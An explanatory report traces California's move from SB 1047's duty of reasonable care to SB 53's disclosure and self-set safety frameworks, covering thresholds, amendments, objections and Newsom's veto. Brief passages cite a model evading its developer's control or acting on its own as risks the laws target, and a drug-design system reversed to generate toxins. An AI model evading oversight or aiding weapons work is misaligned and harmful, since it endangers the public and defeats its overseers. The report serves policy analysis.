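# From SB 1047 to SB 53: how California replaced duties of care for AI developers with duties to disclose

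## What did California set out to regulate, and what kinds of duty could it choose from?

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the companies that build the largest AI models. Since 1 January 2026, the largest of these companies have had to publish and follow a document explaining how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, and to report certain safety incidents to the state. The companies decide most of what the document contains. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further and imposed a legal duty on developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or enable mass-casualty harm. Much of the argument about the change is over legitimacy, meaning whether a statute that makes a company publish and follow its own safety rules gives the people affected by those rules a good reason to accept them.

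State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that he cited concerns about which models the bill covered. Newsom then commissioned a report from an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published it in June 2025. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law had been in force for less than three weeks when the California Legislative Analyst's Office, in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), reviewed a proposed ballot measure for a state commission that would certify developers' safety plans. The question of who should set the standards remained open through 2026.

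### Frontier models and the compute threshold

"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, risk and scale of training, along with the view that the term is hype, and concludes that there is no agreed definition. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 defined a frontier model in relative terms, as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A relative test is awkward in a statute because a company needs to know whether the law covers it, preferably before it spends money on developing a model, and the answer would depend on what its rivals release.

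The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from a broad data set) whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, as the model works through its data. "Training compute" is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

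The count is a total number of operations, not a speed, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), mistakenly described SB 1047's threshold in operations per second. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used by AI companies, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full capacity. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 20,000 chips would need about six months. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for such a run would cost around $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

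The argument for using training compute to estimate a model's danger has three links. First, researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Second, models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. Third, more capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them, so their failures do more harm. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but concede that all three links are loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

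They defend the compute threshold on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing how the model works. A company that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will normally end up with a weaker model, which still serves the regulator's aim. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, had already used the same figure, 10^26, to trigger reports to the federal government. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at a tenth of that, 10^25.

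The compute threshold can cover too few models or too many. When the Legislature passed SB 1047, probably no released model had crossed it. Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data set with an estimated training compute above 10^26. It projected a median of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so a threshold that once covered only a handful of projects may soon cover much of the industry.

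Dangerous models can also fall below the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models at the time would fall below it, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that newer techniques can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem, and the threshold does not count this computation. In his illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when answering. Ansari still regards the threshold as a useful first screen. The Legislature allowed for some of these problems by telling the state's Department of Technology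 to recommend, every year from 2027, whether the definitions should change, though only the Legislature can change them.

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a trigger is, the lighter and more provisional the requirements attached to it should be. They propose using compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, then testing what those models can do to determine which safeguards each one needs. They leave open who decides which test results count as dangerous.

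### The harms in view

SB 1047 and SB 53 aimed at rare and enormous events and left AI's everyday harms to other laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs among the risks that had already materialised.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the term "critical harm" for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with limited human oversight in ways that would be criminal in a person, as well as other harms of similar gravity. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more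 than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with one of the same four kinds of weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

When the Legislature debated the bills, the committee described two cases as evidence for such events. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialist training got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and to explain how to obtain and synthesise them. In a 2022 experiment, researchers reversed a drug-design system's objective so that it sought toxicity, and within six hours they had 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Both cases are alarming, but neither quite justifies the bills. The students obtained instructions, but nobody tested whether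 a novice could carry them out. The drug-design system was a specialised tool that a threshold for giant general-purpose models would never have covered.

The committee acknowledged the gap, calling these the "less-established" risks. It quoted the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, the work of nearly 100 experts, on the dilemma lawmakers face: rules based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Someone who takes that dilemma seriously could favor either kind of duty, because a duty to disclose produces evidence but postpones protection until somebody acts on what the disclosures reveal.

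### The safety frameworks that companies already had

California could build on the safety frameworks that some developers had already written. A safety framework is a document that sets out in advance how a company will recognise a dangerous model and what it will do then. It has four parts, and a simplified example shows how they fit together. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

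- The capability threshold states what the model would have to be able to do to cause concern, say, give a person with basic training in biology substantial help in producing a known pathogen.
- The tests check for that ability, for instance by having biologists question the model before release.
- The safeguards are the measures that the company would then apply, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model.
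- The decision rule connects the other parts: if the tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, the company will not release it until the safeguards work.

In the example, the company makes every judgement, including how much help is "substantial" and who declares that the safeguards work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which state how much danger is acceptable. OpenAI's 2023 document called its limits "risk thresholds", but they were capability thresholds. The public might expect a say in how much danger is acceptable, and a company whose framework covers only capabilities can decide this without stating it.

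Companies had voluntarily promised documents like this in 2023 and 2024, including in the Seoul commitments. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. That understated the bill, because a duty of care that the state can enforce in court is a much larger obligation than a promise to publish a plan. The description fits SB 53 better. In that law's opening findings, the California Legislature said that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and that it was legislating because not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

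### Three kinds of duty

Heim and Koessler break the design of such a law into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure, where to set the threshold, and what to require of models above it. California's two bills were broadly similar on the first four but differed on what to require.

A town that wants to stop its restaurants from poisoning people faces the same choice. It can set a hygiene standard and punish restaurants that fall short. This imposes a substantive duty, because the law itself fixes how safe the restaurant must be, whether the standard is precise (keep chilled food below a given temperature) or general (take reasonable care not to make customers ill).

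The town can instead require each restaurant to write a hygiene plan and follow it, which scholars call management-based regulation. This lets cooks, who know their own kitchens better than the town council does, decide what the plan should contain. But a restaurant could then comply by planning to clean its refrigerator only once a year and doing so.

Or the town can make the restaurant post its plan or its inspection score in the window. A filthy restaurant that posts an honest sign has met this disclosure duty, and the town relies on customers to eat elsewhere. That works less well for AI catastrophes, because the victims of an engineered pathogen may never have been the AI developer's customers. Disclosure protects them only if someone else acts on it, such as a legislator, journalist, employee or court. A hygiene score is also more informative than an AI developer's disclosures under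 SB 53, because an outside inspector gives the score on a common scale, while the developer publishes its own plan and summaries of its own assessments.

SB 53 combines disclosure duties with management-based regulation, so the frequent description of it as a disclosure law is only roughly right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for example, presents the law's demands as "disclosure and transparency obligations". A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Only the duty to publish is about disclosure. The duties to write, implement and comply with the framework are management-based regulation, and the state can take a developer to court and seek a penalty if it breaks its own framework. The law does not specify the standards or methods that go into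 the framework, but the company must follow the ones it has set out, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain.

SB 1047 combined all three kinds of duty. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy. The protocol would also have had to contain protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, so a developer could have followed a weak protocol exactly and still broken the law. SB 53 kept the requirements to write and publish a plan but dropped the requirement that its protections satisfy a duty of reasonable care. In the law's findings, the Legislature comes close to acknowledging this change, stating that the law is meant to create more transparency, while "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The findings express a hope that developers will take due care, but no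 section of the law makes it a general duty.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. A town can set a safe refrigerator temperature because microbiologists worked it out long ago, but legislators had no comparable figure for AI models in 2025. Heim and Koessler's advice about crude triggers also supports the approach. But SB 53 also keeps the second half of their scheme, in which capability tests determine which safeguards a model needs, and it lets the developer choose the tests, the thresholds and the safeguards.

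### Who does what

Under California's constitution, the Senate and Assembly pass a bill, and the Governor signs or vetoes it. SB 53 gives roles to three other state bodies. Only the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, can sue for the law's civil penalties. The Attorney General can go to court if a developer's framework is missing or omits a required topic, or if the developer doesn't follow it, and also receives whistleblower reports from employees. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions. Under the law, none of the three can approve a framework in advance or reject one because its safeguards are weak.

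## What would SB 1047 have required, and why was it vetoed?

Unlike SB 53, the law that replaced it, SB 1047 would have given courts a standard, reasonable care, by which to judge a developer's safety plan. Neither bill let any official approve a plan in advance. The Assembly passed the final text of SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed the next day. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

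### Which models and which harms

The final text of SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average market prices for cloud services. Coverage might often have depended on the cost test, because Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs around $70 million. A developer could therefore have crossed the compute threshold and stayed outside the bill. Falling computing prices would have made this easier.

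From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would have reset the compute figure every year. The $100 million figure would have changed only with inflation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), explained why the compute figure might need to rise or fall. The best models of June 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, and the committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Better training data might one day make a model of that size dangerous, or models of 10^26 operations might prove harmless, in which case the state would waste its attention on them while far larger ones appeared.

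Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Anyone who spent less would have had no duties as a developer. The original developer would have kept some responsibility for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some copies with lighter fine-tuning.

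The duties concerned critical harm, meaning mass-casualty and very costly events. It was enough for a model to have "materially enabled" somebody else to cause the harm. The Legislature did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, gave an example in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. If a model assembled obscure virology papers into the means to make and release a bioweapon, the first exclusion would not apply, because an ordinary person could not have done the same with those papers.

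### What developers would have had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to put security in place against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The security would have had to be strong enough for the risks, including attacks by skilled and well-funded intruders.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under its control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Before shutting a model down, the developer had to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The idea of a full shutdown returned in California's debates of 2026.

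SB 1047 would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, its tests, the conditions under which it would shut the model down and the procedure for changing the protocol. The tests had to address what other people might do to the model after training, and whether someone could use it to create another dangerous model. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. A senior employee had to take responsibility for compliance, and the developer had to review the protocol every year. The developer also had to publish a copy, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full text on request.

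Beyond following the protocol, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to adopt any other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm. This clause would have made it hard to treat the protocol as a complete list of obligations.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. The same requirements would have applied before the developer used the model itself for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, even if it never released the model.

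From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish the auditor's report, again with redactions. The Government Operations Agency had until January 2027 to issue its first binding rules for audits, so the first auditors might have worked without them. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, including an estimate of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm.

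Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The definition covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, a serious failure of controls, unauthorised use of the model to cause critical harm, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. An incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

The bill would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power. To count as a "computing cluster", a system needed a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model,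 keep the records for seven years and be able to cut off the customer's access.

SB 1047 would have let employees take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and barred employers from stopping them or retaliating. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers would have had the same protection. It would have covered warnings about a dangerous model even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply and the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation.

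A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect. Its members would have included specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, along with one person from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. None could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

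Only the Attorney General could sue for the penalties. The maximum for a developer's first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. Penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court order to stop a violation.

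### How a court could have found a protocol inadequate

Reasonable care is the usual standard in the law of negligence. As Calvin put it, it means the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The California Legislature listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had met it:

- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
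- whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk

All four were "relevant but not conclusive".

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who is worried about biological weapons, has a protocol that calls for two biologists to question the model for an afternoon and allows release if neither obtains a usable recipe. The developer follows the protocol and releases the model, and a small group with basic training then uses it to make a pathogen that kills many people. The Attorney General sues. The developer can prove that it followed its protocol, but the court can still ask whether an afternoon was enough. If rivals with similar models had spent weeks on such tests, and had also tried removing the safeguards, the developer would probably lose. If the law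 required only that developers follow their own plans, proof that it had done so would be a strong defence.

Comparing a developer with its rivals would not have settled the case either, because a court could have found that the whole industry had fallen short, for example if every developer had tested for only one afternoon. Failing to carry out the protocol as written would have been a separate violation.

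Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude AI models, saw this link between liability and the quality of the protocol as one of the bill's main benefits. In a letter to Newsom, it warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak" safety practices and face only public disapproval. It proposed adding stronger incentives, such as greater liability, rather than having the state prescribe the practices.

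The weakness of the approach is that a court usually applies it after something has gone wrong. The judge would have had no earlier cases on frontier models and few agreed testing methods to draw on. Each side would have brought experts. Developers could not have known how much testing was enough until the first judgments.

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener made the bill less strict in mid-August, before the Assembly's final vote, in response to complaints from companies, academics and open-source developers. The main changes, as the committee's June analysis and Calvin describe them, were:

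| | Before August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Oversight body | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | The existing Government Operations Agency under a nine-member board |
| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
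| Civil penalties for developers | Available without actual or imminent harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion of a model named as remedies | General power to seek an injunction |
| Fine-tuning | Compute threshold only | Compute threshold plus a fixed $10 million minimum |
| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release |

Under the reasonable assurance standard, a developer would have had to show that its model would be safe enough, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the model will behave. The change to reasonable care meant that the developer would instead have had to show that it had acted as a sensible developer would.

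Some of the amendments strengthened the bill. They required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them to the Frontier Model Division, which had been cut from the bill. They also made the rules for auditors binding and added penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, described the result as about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. It concluded that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain, and it still worried about state intervention before any harm had occurred. The auditors would have checked compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, so private firms working under state rules would have had to interpret that standard before any court did. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an order before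 any harm occurred. Calvin replied in effect that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

### The objections and the replies

Much of the AI industry opposed the bill or had reservations about it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom with serious concerns. The best-known supporters were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and Calvin's group sponsored the bill.

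**Liability and cost.** Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in early August that the bill would hinder investment and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. OpenAI, writing after the amendments, complained of an uncertain legal environment, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, as ThePrint reported. OpenAI also warned that the state would lose talent, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

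*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "remarkably light-touch". The bill required no licence, let companies assess their own risks and did not make them strictly liable, meaning liable for a catastrophe however careful they had been. Companies could not escape it by moving, because it applied to any developer doing business in California, and they were unlikely to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests. This is a good answer to the threat of relocation but a weaker one to OpenAI's complaint about legal uncertainty, because what counts as reasonable care is uncertain until courts have applied the standard. Anthropic would have faced the same uncertainty and thought the burden manageable, but it already had a safety framework and stood to benefit if the law made its rivals adopt one.

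**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish their models' weights, letting anyone download, run and alter them. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing to the Speaker of the Assembly about the amended bill, argued that it would push developers to keep their most capable models closed. They expected small firms that build on open models to suffer, the largest companies to become more dominant, and open development to move elsewhere. They also argued that Californians could still download a dangerous model published in another state.

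Supporters replied that the shutdown duty did not apply to downloaded copies, and that nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have a developer's duties. That would have protected people who modify open models, but Lofgren and Eshoo were also worried about the companies that publish them, which cannot recall the weights or supervise how others use them.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the bill, but in June it had found much the same problem. The bill left the original developer responsible for a model's safety until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing as the original training. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. According to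 leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much fine-tuning by others.

Reasonable care is less than a guarantee, so the August amendments eased the problem that critics had rightly raised about open weights, but did not remove it. Read literally, the amended definition of a derivative also includes a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheap changes that worried the committee. A court might have read it differently, because the protocol still had to explain how the developer tested for the risks of later modifications.

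Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety an unsolved technical problem and said the tests and benchmarks the bill depended on were badly underdeveloped. They cited the linguist Emily Bender's October 2023 congressional testimony, which in their view contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. They wanted lawmakers to focus on misuse already happening, such as scams and non-consensual pornography, and to control the physical tools needed to make weapons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), also considered the requirements premature.

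Bengio and colleagues conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but judged them probable and serious enough to justify testing. If the risks were science fiction, they added, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That does not follow, because a company would have to pay for audits and lawyers even if no catastrophe came. Anthropic had a better reply. It agreed that best practice was still a matter for research, and saw this as a reason both to avoid detailed rules and to make companies invest in that research. SB 1047 left the choice of tests to the developer, so the immaturity of the science is a weaker objection to it than to a bill that fixed the tests by law. That immaturity would still have made it hard for a court to decide what a reasonable developer does.

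**State or federal law.** OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation and argued that harms such as biological and nuclear weapons were "best managed by the federal government and agencies" (quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*). Lofgren and Eshoo had often defended California's laws against federal override, but they thought the state should defer to Congress on this subject.

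Senator Scott Wiener replied to OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047 that it did not criticise a single provision of the bill. His office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), also pointed to supporters with national-security experience: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Defense Department's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, said that its opposition disappointed but did not surprise them.

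Supporters mainly replied that Congress would not act in time. Bengio and colleagues said that Congress was gridlocked and that the Supreme Court had weakened federal agencies by ending Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be the better regulator in theory but did not expect Congress to act soon enough. The federal law OpenAI preferred would have avoided a patchwork of state rules, but waiting for it would have given California no protection in the meantime.

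### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also said that the state had a role in addressing national-security risks and that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose its targets and to the evidence behind it.

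Newsom argued that a model's size and cost are poor guides to its danger, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so. The premise is sound, and the drug-design system described earlier is an example. The Government Operations Agency could not have extended the bill to cheap models, because it had no power to lower the $100 million minimum. His argument supports covering some smaller models, but it doesn't justify exempting the largest. The bill also used compute only to decide which developers had to assess their models, and whether they could release those models depended on the risk they found.

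Newsom added that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He offered no evidence for this prediction about public opinion, and the same criticism applies to every safety law that covers only part of a danger. SB 1047 partly guarded against a false sense of security by requiring a senior officer to tell the Attorney General every year how likely the protocol was to prove insufficient. But that statement would not necessarily have reached the public, and people might well have read a clean audit report as proof of safety.

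Newsom objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and instead applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill did ignore those distinctions, but they matter much less for the harms it addressed than for harms such as a biased hiring tool or a leak of medical records, where the danger comes from how somebody uses the system. A general-purpose chatbot used mostly for homework help can still answer a question about pathogens, and a thief who has its weights can use them in any setting. The bill also let developers take safeguards into account when they tested, so a model that would fail without safeguards could pass with them.

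Newsom's last objection was that the bill did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He presumably meant a study of how fast the systems were improving and towards what dangers. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He overstated his case, because the evidence that lawmakers cited for catastrophic misuse was thin and the committee had described the bill's targets as models not yet known to exist.

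But the companies held some of the best evidence. Anthropic told Newsom in a letter that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years, but it included no data that he could check. SB 1047 would have made developers keep records detailed enough for their tests to be repeated, and publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports. By vetoing the bill for lack of evidence, Newsom also gave up a way to collect more. He preferred to rely on expert work already under way, including guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body. The bill would have required developers to consider that guidance and the state to make its own guidance and audit rules consistent with it.

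Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, because a law can burden harmless uses of large models while missing dangerous small ones. But they would require different changes to the bill, and Newsom did not say which he wanted. He also did not mention liability, audits, open-weight models or the duty of reasonable care, which SB 53 later dropped.

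### Lobbying and the veto

Both opponents and supporters of the bill openly lobbied Newsom. The eight House Democrats opposed to it wrote to him on 15 August, and a week later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked him to veto the bill if it passed. Among supporters, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell addressed their letter to him and to legislative leaders, and Anthropic sent its cautious endorsement directly to his office.

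Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of a wealthy technology industry. In her statement, which Senator Scott Wiener's office included in its response to the veto, she did not identify any meeting, payment or promise that had changed Newsom's mind.

The veto message is mixed evidence that lobbying persuaded Newsom. He echoed Lofgren and Eshoo's complaint that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis, and he shared their concern about innovation. But he rejected the argument, made by OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and both representatives, that California should leave the matter to Washington. The lobbying may have persuaded him, or he may already have agreed with parts of it. The letters also cannot rule out political reasons that he didn't state in the message.

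Wiener objected to the timing of Newsom's criticisms, which he said he would have welcomed while the Legislature could still amend the bill. He promised to work with the Governor's expert group on AI safety when the Legislature returned to the subject the following year.

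## What did the Working Group mean by "trust but verify"?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it was not based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. He asked three scholars for help: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. These three led the Working Group, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as lead writers, and 18 other scholars contributed.

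*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) described its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on what developers know about their own models and make sure others can check what developers claim. The report neither endorsed nor opposed any bill.

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) had promised the Governor and the Legislature a final report by summer 2025. It published a draft on 18 March and the final version on 17 June. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the report as a response to a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, and described the group's task as a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The report contains no forecast of its own and relies on the International AI Safety Report, which found that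 experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The Working Group addressed the more useful question of how a state should make rules while experts disagree.

### What changed after the March draft

The Working Group received more than 60 comments on the draft, mostly from academics, companies and non-profit groups. Its invited reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047.

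The final version added new evidence of dangerous capabilities, some of it only weeks old. In April, OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The companies had published all three findings themselves, so the state's best new evidence depended on what they were willing to release.

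The Working Group also revised its advice. It more sharply criticised thresholds based only on compute, put more emphasis on starting incident reporting with a narrow list of harms, and discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. It clarified that the report's "safe harbors" (protections from legal action) were for outside researchers, not AI companies. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, had warned that limiting developers' liability would be a "risky bet" while the size of the danger was unknown.

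### Acting before the harm is visible

Lofgren and Eshoo had opposed SB 1047 partly because there was little scientific evidence that AI models caused mass casualties. Bommasani and colleagues use a broader idea of evidence. Policymakers can often wait for randomised trials in medicine, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that, so they also count simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The example is a little too favourable to their argument, because physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, while AI researchers have no comparable theory.

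The broader definition matters because the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed lack a record of past harm. Like the Assembly committee, the Working Group separated established harms, such as scams and bias, from AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. It called the evidence for the latter group unclear but growing. It advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. SB 1047's exclusion for easily found information had a similar aim. The Working Group did not say how much evidence of marginal risk would justify a rule of a given strictness.

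The Working Group used the early internet to show how waiting could make problems harder to fix. Engineers designed the first networks for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. He lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. A court convicted Morris, but the network's weaknesses remained, and they became harder to fix as more businesses and users depended on it. The Working Group concluded that lawmakers should act while a technology is still easy to change. A mistake in an early law can become just as hard to undo, which may be why the group also wanted officials to be able to revise thresholds and reporting rules.

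Lawmakers who accept all this still need information, and the developers have most of it. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. On average, they scored 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. The Working Group therefore recommended disclosure first, to produce evidence for later rules. If developers had to describe their safety practices, for example, lawmakers could better judge whether further measures were necessary. That summer, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued in a journal article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, that disagreement among experts should prompt policymakers to speed up the collection of evidence.

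### What the oil companies knew

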